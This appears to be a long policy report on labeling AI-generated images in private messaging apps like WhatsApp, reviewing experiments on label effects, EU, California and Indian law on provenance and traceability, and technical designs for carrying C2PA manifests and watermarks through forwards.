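In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 SD. If answers follow a bell curve, that moves a typical person from the 50th percentile of the unlabeled group to about the 44th. A label calling the image manipulated lowered belief by 0.27 SD, about twice as much. In the second experiment, a label that mentioned AI and warned that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 SD.

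A German experiment found a larger effect for the plain AI label. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users 12 posts each in April 2025 and asked whether the events in the pictures had happened. An "AI-generated" label on an AI-made picture lowered the rating by 0.27 standard deviations, and a "Misleading" label had about the same effect.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues surveyed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Participants rejected false claims with AI-made images 82.1% of the time without a label and 84.9% with one. The share fooled fell from 17.9% to 15.1%, so the label helped about one in six of those who would otherwise have believed the claim.

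Labels on text have less consistent effects. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans short arguments about public policy. According to Hedrih's *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (2026), the arguments moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and a label naming AI as the author made no difference, even though most participants believed the label. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a label made an article seem less accurate and less interesting but did not change support for the policy it described.

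In China, Li and Yang found that AI labels had no significant effect on how accurate or credible people judged text to be. Another Chinese experiment showed 433 people posts about food safety and disease, written in the style of the social platform Weibo. AI labels lowered trust in the true posts and raised it in the false ones, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*.

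### Doubting a picture and sharing it anyway

People share things for reasons other than accuracy, such as humor or anger. In the two American experiments, the "AI-generated" label changed people's stated willingness to share by −0.04 and −0.07 SD, too little to distinguish from zero. In the first experiment, the three labels that did not mention AI, including "Manipulated" and "False", did reduce willingness to share. These are survey answers, and real forwarding may differ.

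*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a study with 11,044 participants, found that AI labels made people less willing to share political posts, even when the posts' claims were true.

The disagreement matters because a small change in forwarding can greatly change a rumor's reach. Each Uttar Pradesh group passed misinformation to 3.68 groups. If a label cut that number by 10%, to 3.31, and stayed on every copy, a rumor would reach about 480 groups instead of 770, according to the formula that Liu and colleagues used.

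### Do people read "AI" as "false"?

To separate these two ideas, Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed each participant six posts of every combination of true or false claim and AI-made or human-made image. If labels made people think harder, judgments should have improved across the board. Instead, seeing labels in the feed had these effects:

| Image | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made, usually labeled | People believed it less | People believed it less |
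| Human-made, usually unlabeled | No clear change | People believed it more |

Participants used the label as a shortcut for "false" and its absence for "true". Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They still liked the labels, and about 76% wanted them on real platforms.

This shortcut is especially risky for real photographs with small AI edits. Meta had this problem when its "Made with AI" label appeared on pictures whose owners considered them real, and it changed the wording to "AI Info" after complaints. WhatsApp's "AI content" tag for channels could cause the same confusion, because it covers even photographs brightened with AI.

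The size of that risk is uncertain. Höltervennhoff and colleagues put false AI labels on some of the human-made images they showed to a third of their participants, and belief in true claims did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Each of those participants saw only two mislabeled posts with true claims, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

Softer wording may not solve the problem. In the second American experiment, labeling an image "edited or digitally altered" reduced its credibility about as much as labeling it AI-generated. All of those images were fakes, however, so the result may not apply to retouched photographs.

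### Pictures without a label

Pawelczyk and colleagues also measured how labels affect the way people see unlabeled pictures. Participants saw six AI-made and six authentic pictures, and in the groups with labels, only three of the AI-made pictures were labeled. Seeing labels raised the perceived authenticity of unlabeled pictures by 0.057 SD, about a fifth of the direct effect. The larger survey of 11,044 people also found that partial labeling made unlabeled content seem more authentic.

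In chats, most false items would have no AI label, so even a weak side effect could cancel the benefit. On the German study's scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered a picture's rating by 0.091 and raised the ratings of unlabeled pictures by 0.019. If *L* is the share of false items with a label, the average change in belief in false items is roughly:

−0.091L + 0.019(1 − L)

This is zero when *L* is about 17%. In the earlier estimate for India, a perfect checker could label about 12% of false items, assuming that most AI tools add marks and nearly all marks survive. At that level, labels would slightly increase belief in false items overall.

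The calculation is only a rough guide. The gain for unlabeled AI-made pictures alone was 0.011, which was not statistically significant and would put the break-even point at about 11%. Participants also saw labels on a quarter of the posts. Labels would be much rarer in most chats, so the side effect would probably be weaker there. Still, labeling only AI content may not reduce belief in rumors overall.

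Labeling genuine material might counter the side effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on fact-checking labels in which adding a "Verified" label removed the extra trust in unlabeled headlines. Capture records could have the same effect once enough photographs have them.

### What people make of the "Forwarded" tag

WhatsApp's "Forwarded" tag is the closest thing to a provenance label that people already see in private chats. *Moving Forward Against Misinformation or Stepping Back?* (Tandoc, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2022), a study funded by WhatsApp, tested the tag on 266 users in Singapore. Each person rated the credibility of two messages about homosexuality, one with the tag and one without. The average credibility rating was 3.27 out of 7 with the tag and 3.47 without it.

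Interviews and group discussions with another 64 people showed that this small average effect hid opposite reactions. Some people became more cautious when they saw the tag. Others took it to mean nobody had altered the message, and one thought the double arrow made a message more reliable because more people had forwarded it. Some mainly saw the tag as a sign that the sender had made little effort. A few had never noticed it before the interview.

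A British survey of 2,000 people in 2024 found that misunderstandings of WhatsApp's "forwarded" tags are common. Loughborough University reports that only about 10% understood the tags as WhatsApp intended, as a prompt to question a message whose source is unknown. About as many took them as a sign of accurate, trustworthy or useful content. About half did not remember the tags or were unsure what they meant. The most common misreading was that they marked popular entertainment, such as jokes and videos.

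By then the tags had been in the app for more than five years. A C2PA record is harder to explain than a "Forwarded" tag, so people are unlikely to understand it through familiarity alone.

### Corrections and reduced exposure

A message that explains what is wrong can do more than a tag. During Zimbabwe's first COVID-19 lockdown, Bowles, Larreguy and Liu (*Countering misinformation via WhatsApp*, 2020) worked with Kubatana, a civil society organization with about 27,000 WhatsApp subscribers. Kubatana sent one message on how the virus spreads and, a week later, another debunking a fake cure. Each week, randomly chosen subscriber lists got the message on Monday and the rest on Saturday. A survey on the Thursday in between compared the two groups.

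Those who had received the message scored 0.26 SD (about 7 percentage points) higher on factual questions. To measure behavior, the researchers asked people how many activities on a list they had done. Only some lists included visiting friends or family, so the difference in average totals gave an estimate of the share who had made such visits, and nobody had to admit to one. The estimate was 37% among people still waiting for the message and 7% among those who had received it.

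A 30-point drop after one short message is surprisingly large, and this indirect method gives imprecise estimates. Only 1–2% of Kubatana's subscribers answered the surveys, and all had chosen to receive its messages. The study is better evidence that a trusted sender can correct people on WhatsApp than of the effect's likely size in an ordinary group.

Reducing exposure to rumors seems to have less effect. In *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had people in Brazil avoid pictures, videos and audio on WhatsApp in the weeks before the 2022 presidential election. An earlier version of the paper, *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds*, reports that participants encountered significantly fewer of the widely circulating false rumors. But according to a summary by VoxDev, a development research site, they were no less likely to believe false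 news, and their political views were no less polarized.

Fewer rumors in a person's chats did not produce fewer false beliefs, possibly because the participants had heard the same rumors elsewhere or already believed them. A few weeks may also be too short to change political views, and avoiding all media would have removed some accurate news too. WhatsApp measures the success of its forwarding limits by counting forwards, but fewer forwards may not mean fewer false beliefs.

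A label adds a fact about a rumor without removing it, so its effect could differ from that of removal. But a label gives much less information than Kubatana's messages did, and it doesn't come from a source the recipient has chosen to trust.

### Families, party groups and small screens

Most of the label experiments used posts from strangers, and several hid or blurred the account names. We are therefore partly guessing how people would react to a label on a picture from their mother or their political party.

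Some interviewees in Singapore paid more attention to the tag when the sender had a record of forwarding false stories. A trusted sender might lead people to ignore a label. People who want to deceive others also name reputable sources in their messages to gain trust. Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) studied this tactic among 2,580 British WhatsApp users in *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*. A publisher's signature could help because it is much harder to fake than a name.

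Members of party groups may dismiss a label on a picture that supports their side. In the Singapore experiment, people rated messages they agreed with as more credible, but there was no sign that the tag worked differently on those messages. However, the experiment was a survey, without other group members watching, and people in a real party group may also forward something to show loyalty.

**Literacy.** A written label doesn't help someone who cannot read it. Loughborough University found that older users and people with less formal education were less likely to know the British tags. Most participants in the label experiments were younger and better educated. In the German sample, the average age was 31 and 60% had a higher education qualification. Icons don't require reading, but people can misinterpret them, as happened with the double arrow.

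A label on a phone has to fit beside a small picture in a fast-moving conversation. Some participants in the mock feed found the icon too hard to see, while others thought it got in the way of the image. A smaller screen would probably make both problems worse.

### Could a few attentive readers warn the rest?

Labels might still be useful if most people ignore them, because in a group only one person has to speak up. If each of *m* members has an independent chance *q* of noticing a label, understanding it and warning the others, then:

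P(at least one warning) = 1 − (1 − q)^m

If each member has a 1% chance of posting a warning, the chance that at least one does is about 65% in a group of 104, the median size in the Uttar Pradesh data, and 8% in a family group of eight.

One participant in Singapore said the "Forwarded" tag made it less awkward to tell someone that a message was false, because the sender had not written it. A provenance label could make this easier still by providing evidence, such as a date that contradicts the caption. The results from Zimbabwe suggest that people will listen if they trust the person correcting them.

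But members rarely corrected each other in the messages donated from real private groups. If each member has a 0.1% chance of posting a warning, instead of 1%, even the group of 104 has only a 10% chance of getting one. The warning also stays behind when people forward the picture, so someone in each new group has to notice the label and write another. Members who read "AI" as "false", or take a missing label as reassurance, may be worse off than they were without labels.

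The evidence that people misread a plain "AI" label is stronger than the evidence that a few readers will protect the others. A record that shows an old date or the original picture may work better, because it gives people a specific reason to object. Researchers could test this by adding such records to pictures in some volunteers' groups and counting how often members challenge or forward the pictures.

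## What does the law require of messaging services?

The European Union, California and India now all require AI companies to mark what their generators produce. Of the three, only California clearly orders some messaging services to keep those marks, starting on 1 January 2027. Separately, India wants messaging services to be able to identify a message's original sender, a demand that WhatsApp is fighting in court.

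| Question | European Union | California | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark content? | AI companies; professional users must also disclose deepfakes | AI companies, and later camera and phone makers | Services with tools for making or spreading synthetic media |
| Who must keep the mark? | No duty on services that only carry files | Large online platforms, including "mass messaging platforms" | Metadata has to be permanent, but a messaging app's duty is unclear |
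| Who must show it? | Professional users who make deepfakes | Large online platforms | Platforms |
| Does the rule reach private encrypted messages? | Only through the AI company's duty to mark | Probably, in apps that allow groups of more than 100 | Unsettled |
| From what date? | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older generators | 2 August 2026 for AI companies, 1 January 2027 for platforms, 1 January 2028 for new cameras | 20 February 2026 |

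China's rules, described earlier, also put duties on services that distribute content, but mainly for content that people publish.

### Europe regulates the generator

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that offer AI systems, to mark synthetic images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable form. Deployers, the people and organizations that use AI systems professionally, must tell their audience when they have made a deepfake, or when AI wrote a text that they publish to inform people about a matter of public interest. The requirement for text does not apply if a human reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

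A messaging service that only carries other people's files is in neither group. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that companies that only transmit AI content made by others are not deployers. The Commission's examples are hosting services, online platforms and broadcasters, and a messaging service seems to fit the same description. The Commission "strongly encouraged" such companies to preserve marks and help people detect AI content, but the AI Act does not require them to. The guidelines are not binding, and other EU laws may impose additional duties.

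Most people who make or forward a picture in a private chat are exempt too. A man who generates a picture of a flooded street and sends it to his family group as a joke doesn't have to disclose anything, because the Act exempts purely personal use. The Commission applies the same exemption to individuals who spread deepfakes on social media in a personal capacity. But the company behind the generator still has to mark the pictures it produces, even when they are for personal use, such as the Christmas card in the Commission's example.

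A political consultant who makes the same picture for a campaign is a deployer and must disclose that it is AI-generated, at the latest when people first see it. The Commission suggests that deployers require their distributors by contract to show the label. That doesn't work for a rumor spreading through a WhatsApp group, because the members have no contract with the consultant. The consultant's safest option is to print the label on the picture, where it would survive re-encoding. Supporters who forward the picture in a personal capacity have no duty to keep the label and could crop it out.

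The AI company's duty is therefore the EU rule most likely to affect private chats. Article 50 requires marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable". A manifest that disappears when someone sends the picture on WhatsApp is hard to call robust, so AI companies have a legal reason to add a watermark as well.

The Act requires marking in complete AI systems that developers release under open-source licenses, but not in open-weight models or other components published on their own. The Commission only encourages developers of such components to build marking in.

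The Commission also published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026 to help companies meet these duties. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), the code has one section for providers and one for deployers, so it has no separate section for services that carry files.

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which moved the deadline for generators already on the market before 2 August to start marking their output to 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Newer generators still had to comply from 2 August, and both dates have now passed.

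### Which messaging apps does California cover?

California's AI Transparency Act began in 2024 as a law for large AI companies. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) extended it to platforms and camera makers, and the governor signed two further amendments on 30 September 2026. The duties start in stages:

- **2 August 2026.** AI companies have to put a hidden mark in pictures, video and sound that their systems create or substantially alter.
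- **1 January 2027.** Large online platforms have to detect, show and preserve provenance data. Sites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly offer ones that leave no mark.
- **1 January 2028.** Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders have to mark recordings by default on newly produced devices. The mark includes the device and the time, but the law does not ask for a location.

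SB 1000, one of the September amendments, removed a threshold that had limited the first duty to AI systems with more than a million monthly users (CalMatters, 2026). It also lets the hidden mark link to a web page with the required details, such as the system's name and version. This suits invisible watermarks, which can hold little data.

The platform duties apply to services with more than two million monthly users. A "large online platform" includes any "mass messaging platform", meaning a direct messaging service that lets people send content to more than 100 users at once. WhatsApp allows groups of up to 1,024 members and Telegram allows up to 200,000, so both appear to qualify. An app that capped its groups at 100 members would not qualify, however many users it had.

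WhatsApp could still dispute this. The definition starts with "public-facing social media platform" and then lists other types of service, so a court might decide that "public-facing" applies to the whole list. Meta could then argue that private chats are not public-facing. The bill's history weakens this argument. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), shows that an earlier draft covered any messaging platform with more than two million monthly users, however few people each user could message at once. Legislators later narrowed this to mass messaging instead of removing messaging altogether.

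The law has no exemption for encryption or for small chats within a qualifying app, so its duties apparently cover a photo that a woman sends only to her brother.

### Is shrinking a photo the same as stripping it?

From January, a large platform may not "knowingly strip any system provenance data or digital signature" from content, to the extent that keeping it is technically feasible. The 2025 version covered content people upload to or distribute on the platform. The other September amendment, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), added content they download.

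WhatsApp's client would probably break this rule if it kept handling photos as it did in the tests described earlier. In its defense, the company could point out that the client makes a smaller copy on the sender's phone and uploads only that copy, so the manifest was never in the uploaded file. This defense is weak because the company writes the client and decides what the client copies. The company might also deny acting "knowingly", since it can't see which private photos have manifests, but it does know that its software discards them.

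Technical feasibility is a better defense. Document mode shows that the client can deliver a file intact, but sending every photo that way would use far more data. Shrinking a photo would make its original manifest fail validation, and signing a new one for every photo would be costly at WhatsApp's scale. The statute mentions technical feasibility but not cost, so a court would have to decide how much expense matters in judging what is "feasible."

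The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) records a related objection from two trade groups, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association. They complained that the bill, then before the legislature, did not settle who is liable when somebody modifies content downstream. A forwarded picture may have passed through several apps, and the last one can't preserve a record that the first one dropped.

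California still lets apps remove some metadata for privacy. "System provenance data" excludes anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular user, so WhatsApp could keep deleting GPS coordinates while preserving the record that an AI system made a picture. Signatures are more difficult because the stripping ban covers every digital signature, and the Act defines a signature as something that identifies the "user or entity" vouching for the information. A photographer who signs with a personal certificate could be identifiable from it. AB 2713 exempts platforms from maintaining personal information, but that exemption is attached to the duties to detect and show provenance, and the stripping ban is in a separate clause.

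### What California users should be able to see

A large platform must also show clearly and conspicuously whether a file has provenance data or a signature, and which AI system or device made it. Users must be able to inspect the details in the app, through a link, or by downloading the data. The recipient's client could do all of this after decryption. Google Messages already shows much of this information, but a record that takes several taps to find may not count as conspicuous.

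The download option used to include the picture. Copyright owners feared that this would help piracy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). Legislators changed the option to cover only the provenance data, in a format that people can't easily attach to unrelated content. The change should also make it a little harder for someone to attach a genuine record to a fake.

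Platforms can ignore data that neither follows nor works with a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. C2PA manifests presumably meet this requirement. Apple's reference images may not, because Apple built its system separately, and a SynthID watermark on its own may not either. A picture could therefore reach the recipient with a readable watermark that the app has no duty to check.

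But AB 2713 also extends the detection duty to provenance data "otherwise associated with" a file. That might include a manifest stored in a repository, which a client could find through a watermark. If courts read the phrase that broadly, an app might have to look up pictures automatically. Unless the app used one of the private lookup methods described earlier, it would reveal to the repository what people were sharing. The amendment does not address this privacy risk.

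The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day of non-compliance is a separate violation. If a court treated an app's practice of stripping manifests as one violation a day, the penalties for a year would total about $1.8 million (365 × $5,000), which Meta could easily afford. If each stripped photo counted separately, the penalties for a single day could reach billions of dollars. The daily rule suggests the lower figure, but state and local prosecutors could argue for more.

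SB 1000 also removed an older requirement that AI companies offer users a visible label. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, its author, State Senator Josh Becker, argued that visible labels imply that unlabeled content is authentic. The German and American experiments described earlier support this concern. The platform duties could create the same problem, though, because unmarked pictures would appear without a notice. Becker also acknowledged that some marks do not yet survive file compression.

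### India's rules for synthetic media

India amended its Information Technology Rules on 10 February 2026 and gave companies ten days to comply. The amendment covers "synthetically generated information", which Business Today's *Govt tightens rules on AI-generated content, mandates labels and faster takedowns* (2026) describes as audio, visual or audio-visual content. The labeling rules therefore don't seem to cover AI-written text messages.

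In India, the main duty falls on online services that offer tools for creating or disseminating synthetic media, according to DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026), a notice from a data security body. These services must label synthetic media prominently and, as Open's *Centre Notifies Strict Guidelines to Counter AI Misinformation and Deepfakes* (2026) reported, embed permanent metadata where technically possible. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) adds that services have wider duties to detect, block and label synthetic media proactively, and must remove unlawful content within three hours of being flagged.

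Outlook Money's *India's IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) calls the metadata "non-removable" and mentions a unique identifier in each file. This amounts to some kind of ban on removing the metadata, at least for the service that embedded it. It is less certain that a messaging app breaks the rules when its client shrinks a picture and drops metadata that another company's generator added.

WhatsApp's position depends largely on the meaning of "disseminating". Every messaging app helps people spread pictures, so a broad reading would cover private chats. A narrower reading would cover only tools meant for synthetic media, such as an image generator inside the app. WhatsApp could also argue that it can't detect or block what it can't read. Its servers can't, but its client could check for a manifest and show a label. Blocking would be much more intrusive, because the client would be enforcing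 a government rule inside private conversations.

Public channels are an easier case because WhatsApp can read them. It has a new AI label for channels, which administrators in certain countries must use. The label looks like a response to rules of this kind, although the company has not named the countries.

### The demand to name a first sender

An older Indian requirement, Rule 4(2) of the 2021 Information Technology Rules, concerns people instead of files. Bhatt & Joshi Associates' *WhatsApp Challenges IT Rules 2021 Traceability Clause* explains that large services that mainly provide messaging must be able to identify the "first originator" of a message if ordered to by a court or by an authority acting under Section 69 of the Information Technology Act, which covers official interception. The orders must serve purposes such as protecting state security or public order. If a message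 came from abroad, the rule treats the first person who sent it within India as the originator.

WhatsApp challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court in May 2021. It wants the court to declare the rule unconstitutional and beyond the government's powers under the Act, and to rule out criminal liability for not complying. The company argues that tracing would force it to break end-to-end encryption and violate the privacy and free speech of hundreds of millions of users, according to Supreme Today's *WhatsApp threatens to exit India over encryption rules* (2024). Its lawyer, Tejas Karia, told the court that "if we are told to break encryption, then WhatsApp goes", according to Maktoob Media's *We will leave India if told to break encryption*.

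The government replied in 2021 that privacy is not an absolute right, that it would use tracing only for serious offenses and as a last resort, and that WhatsApp was responsible for finding a technical way to do it. The government also has a real problem to solve, because when rumors about kidnappers led to killings in 2018, the police could read the messages on people's phones but could not tell who had started the rumors.

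A service could trace messages without decrypting them, so whether tracing "breaks" encryption depends partly on what "breaks" means. For example, each client could send the server a hash of every message, and the server could store it with the sender's account and the time. When the police found a message on a phone, they would compute its hash and ask the service who had sent it first. But the service could then test whether any user had ever sent a particular text, which would defeat much of the purpose of encryption. It would also need a record of every message, because nobody knows in advance which one a court will ask about. Cryptographers have designed more limited tracing schemes, but keeping records that can identify senders still creates some risk for the users they cover.

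WhatsApp's objection is stronger than the government's focus on serious crimes suggests, because the legal limits apply only when an official asks for a name, and the records would cover people who are never suspected of anything.

In March 2024 India's Supreme Court sent a group of related cases to the Delhi High Court. At a hearing on 25 April the judges asked whether any other country had considered the issue, and WhatsApp's lawyer replied that no such rule existed anywhere else, "not even in Brazil". The court scheduled the next hearing for 14 August 2024, according to Udayavani's *Delhi HC adjourns hearing on Facebook, WhatsApp pleas challenging IT rules* (2024). No judgment on the rule's validity appears to have followed, so it remains on the books.

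### A file's history and a sender's identity

People easily confuse these demands, because both concern where something "came from". They require different things of an app:

| | Preserving a file's record | Identifying the first sender |
|---|---|---|
| What it can establish | Which camera or AI system made the file, and when | Which account first sent the message |
| Where the information is | In the encrypted file | In records that the service can use |
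| Who learns it | People in the chat | The service and the authorities |
| What happens after a screenshot | The record disappears | The trace leads to whoever sent the screenshot |

A messaging company can carry a manifest without knowing it exists, but to trace senders, it has to make information about a private conversation available to someone outside that conversation.

The first person to send a picture may also not be the one who started the rumor about it. Suppose the woman photographs the flood in 2019 and sends the picture to her brother, and years later a stranger forwards it with the caption "this morning". If a service traced the picture, it would find the woman, who said nothing false. If it traced the caption, it might find the stranger, or somebody who had copied the words from a website. Each separately uploaded copy of a viral file could also lead to a different "originator".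 A capture date in the file would have corrected the rumor without identifying anyone.

The unique identifiers that both California and India call for in AI-made files can blur the distinction. An identifier doesn't name anyone, but the AI company may keep a log that connects it to the account that generated the file. If messaging apps preserved the identifier through every forward, the police could take it from any copy and ask the AI company for the account holder's name. California limits this risk somewhat by restricting the personal information that an AI company's checking tool can collect or reveal, but a court may still be able to order the company to search its logs.

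## Which changes to apps, phones and AI models would help most?

Messaging apps would help most by checking a picture's manifest before compressing the picture, then sending the manifest inside the encrypted message. Provenance would survive ordinary forwards, and the company running the app would learn nothing new. Watermark readers on phones would help identify AI-made pictures that people screenshot or crop. Neither change would stop a determined deceiver. Cryptographers have designed ways to trace a message to its first sender, which might catch some deceivers, but tracing reduces privacy much more than either change and gives recipients no information about the picture.

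### Keeping the manifest without the location

Apps strip metadata partly to protect the people who take pictures, so an app that kept manifests would need a way to remove the sensitive parts. C2PA allows this and calls it redaction. The signed claim in a manifest contains a hash of each assertion, while the assertions are stored outside it. A client can therefore delete the location but keep its hash, and the camera's signature still verifies. The client then adds an "update manifest" that records what kind of information it deleted. Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.83.0*, the documentation for an open-source C2PA library, includes example code for this.

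The redaction rules suit messaging well. Software may delete the location, camera details or thumbnail, but not the hard binding or the list of actions, where a manifest records the use of AI. A sender could therefore redact the location of a photograph, but not any record of AI use. Signers can also mix random data into an assertion before hashing it. Otherwise, someone might recover a deleted location by testing likely addresses against the hash that remains.

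A signature can identify a photographer even when the manifest doesn't include her name. If a phone signed every photo with the same key, anyone could match a picture she posted anonymously with one she posted under her own name. The Pixel 10 avoids this by using a new key and certificate for each photo, as Lynch and Hanna explain. Before issuing a certificate, Google's server confirms that the request comes from a genuine phone running the genuine camera app, but it does not require a user account. Part of the protection still depends on Google keeping its promise not to log internet addresses that could connect a certificate to a person.

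Checking whether a certificate has been revoked can also compromise privacy. After Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III could sign an AI-generated image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Golaszewski found that an Adobe checking tool still showed the signature as valid months later. C2PA makes revocation checks optional for privacy reasons, and software that does check must query an online service. If each photo has its own certificate, that query could reveal which photo somebody is looking at. Golaszewski recommends downloadable lists of revoked certificates, which a phone could search without sending a query, but C2PA's specifications forbid them.

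Golaszewski also found that someone can replace the trusted timestamp in a manifest without invalidating the signature. This is a serious flaw for chats, where an old date is often the most useful fact in the record. The proposed fix is to put the timestamp inside the data that the camera signs.

Instead of deleting the location, a client could replace it with the kind of proof that Awan and Collomosse developed, which shows that the location in the manifest is near a given city. A laptop can verify one in about 0.2 seconds, but C2PA has no standard field for such proofs yet. The proof would be wrong about where the photo was taken if the camera had recorded a false position. It also needs a signed location, but the Pixel 10 Pro leaves its GPS data out of the hash.

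### A provenance note inside the message

Compression breaks the hard binding whatever the manifest contains, so redaction doesn't solve this problem. The client can get around it by checking the manifest before compressing the file. It would then write a short note, such as "Camera photo, 3 June 2026", and put it in the encrypted message beside the hop count. The note would include a hash of the compressed picture to tie it to that picture.

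Suppose the woman's phone signs her photograph of the flooded street:

1. Her client checks the manifest, finds it valid, compresses the picture and sends it to her brother with the note. The hop count is zero.
2. He forwards it to a colleague. His client copies the note and raises the hop count to one. The picture is the same stored file, so its hash still matches.
3. The colleague forwards it to a neighborhood group. The hop count is now two, and the note has not changed.
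4. In October a member of that group forwards it to another group with the caption "this morning". The hop count is three, and everyone there can see the June date below the picture.
5. Somebody takes a screenshot and sends it to a third group. The client treats the screenshot as a new picture, so the hop count returns to zero and the note is gone.

The client could sometimes restore the note lost in a screenshot by comparing the screenshot's fingerprint with those of pictures recently received on the same phone, then copying the note from the matching picture. This would fail if the sender had deleted the chat containing the original or had taken the screenshot on another device. With 5,000 pictures to compare and a one-in-ten-million chance of a false match with each, the client would attach a wrong note to about one new picture in 2,000. The wording would therefore have to be cautious,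 such as "This looks like a photo from June 2026". Nobody appears to have tried this method.

The note would add well under a kilobyte to each message, and WhatsApp could probably introduce it without changing how its servers work. Older versions of the app would drop the note, so it would be unreliable until most people had updated. Even then, many copies would lack it, because people often save a picture and send it as a new message. Those copies would have a note only if the file still had its manifest or the app found a match on the phone.

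### What if the sender's app lies?

A note like this contains whatever the client that created it put there, so someone with a modified client could attach "Camera photo, 3 June 2026" to an AI-generated picture. Every unmodified client along the chain would then pass the false note on. WhatsApp's servers could not detect that it was false because they cannot read it.

C2PA warns that an attacker who gets control of a signing system can sign any file in that system's name. In a messaging app with billions of users, some will try to do this. One defense is to make the phone prove that it is running the official client. C2PA suggests such checks, which Android and Apple phones support, for software that signs manifests.

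It would be safer to send the original signer's evidence as well as the client's summary. If the redacted manifest travels in the encrypted message, each recipient's client can verify the camera's signature for itself and read the date from the manifest. The liar can no longer invent a camera photo. He can still attach a genuine manifest to the wrong picture, because the recipients don't have the original file and can't check its hash. An app could deal with this in several ways:

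- It could show the signed thumbnail from the manifest beside the picture. This would expose a photograph of a different flood, but not a small edit. The client would also have to leave the thumbnail out if the sender had cropped somebody from the picture.
- It could upload an encrypted copy of the original, which a recipient's phone would download only if the recipient asked for a full check. The sender would use several more megabytes of data for each photo. The file would also expose any GPS data outside the manifest unless the camera had left that data out of the hash, as the Pixel does.
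- It could send a mathematical proof that the small picture came from the signed original.

Mathematical proof is the most complete solution. *VerITAS* (Datta, Chen and Boneh) uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that someone applied only certain edits to a signed photo. The recipient doesn't need to see the original or trust the editing software. But making the proofs could take up to 120 gigabytes of memory, according to *HyperVerITAS* (Greiner, Mowery and Soni, 2026), which presents a successor designed to use less. No messaging app appears to have tried either system.

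*JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) describes a lighter method in which the camera signs a picture in blocks, so that a cropped copy can keep a valid signature. That would help people who crop a picture before sharing it, but messaging apps would still break the signature when they shrink and recompress the picture.

For everyday photos, the signed manifest and a thumbnail are probably enough. They would give a recipient good reason to doubt the caption in the flood example, and they need no new cryptography. A newsroom or a court should ask for the original.

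### Reading watermarks on the phone

A watermark reader on the recipient's phone could identify an AI-made picture even after the screenshot in step 5. It would be better to build the reader into the phone's operating system than into each messaging app, because one reader could then cover every app, the photo gallery and new screenshots. Google and Apple both make phone operating systems and use SynthID, so they could do this without waiting for WhatsApp.

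The main obstacle is that anyone who can study a decoder can learn to erase or forge the mark, as Fairoze and colleagues explain. A phone maker could keep the decoder in protected hardware and limit how many pictures it checks each day. That would slow attackers down, but they could get around the limit by buying more phones.

*PP-Mark* (2026) describes a watermark that anyone can verify, with a cryptographic receipt for each picture. The receipt covers the exact value of every pixel, so ordinary compression invalidates it, and issuing a new one is projected to take 17 seconds. Software can still score the watermark in a compressed copy, but the score is weaker evidence than the receipt.

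*Origin Lens* (2026) presents a design for a phone app that checks an image's manifest first and uses other signs of AI when there is no cryptographic record. That order makes sense because a signature is stronger evidence, but a messaging client should read the watermark even when the manifest is valid. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* points out that an AI-generated picture can carry a valid manifest that labels it as human-made. If the manifest and the watermark conflict, the client should tell the user and not mark the picture as verified.

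A phone can read a watermark without revealing anything to anyone else, as long as the result stays on the phone. If the operating system reported results to its maker, that would be a form of the client-side scanning that critics oppose.

### Slowing down suspicious pictures

An app could also make some pictures harder to forward. WhatsApp already does this with highly forwarded messages. *SoK* (2022), a review of moderation in encrypted services, notes that WhatsApp also puts a search button beside them so people can look up the claim online. An app that found an AI mark could show the prompt, "An AI tool made this picture. Forward it anyway?"

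The earlier formula for a rumor's growth shows how much a pause would have to achieve. If each chat passes a rumor to *R* others and the pause makes a share *d* of forwarders give up, *R* falls to R × (1 − d). The rumor dies out only if:

d > 1 − 1/R

For a rumor with an *R* of 1.2, deterring 17% of forwards is enough to stop it from growing. For misinformation in the Uttar Pradesh data, where each group passed it to 3.68 others, the pause would have to deter 73%. That seems unlikely, since "AI-generated" labels barely changed what people in the American experiments said they would share. But a pause also takes effort to get past, so it might deter more forwards than a label. Nobody appears to have tested a pause that depends on provenance.

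Slowing the forwarding of every picture without a provenance record would be a mistake for now. So few pictures have one that the rule would affect nearly everything people send, including family photos and real flood warnings. It would slow down people with cheaper phones more than owners of the newest ones, and it would penalize activists who had removed their records for safety.

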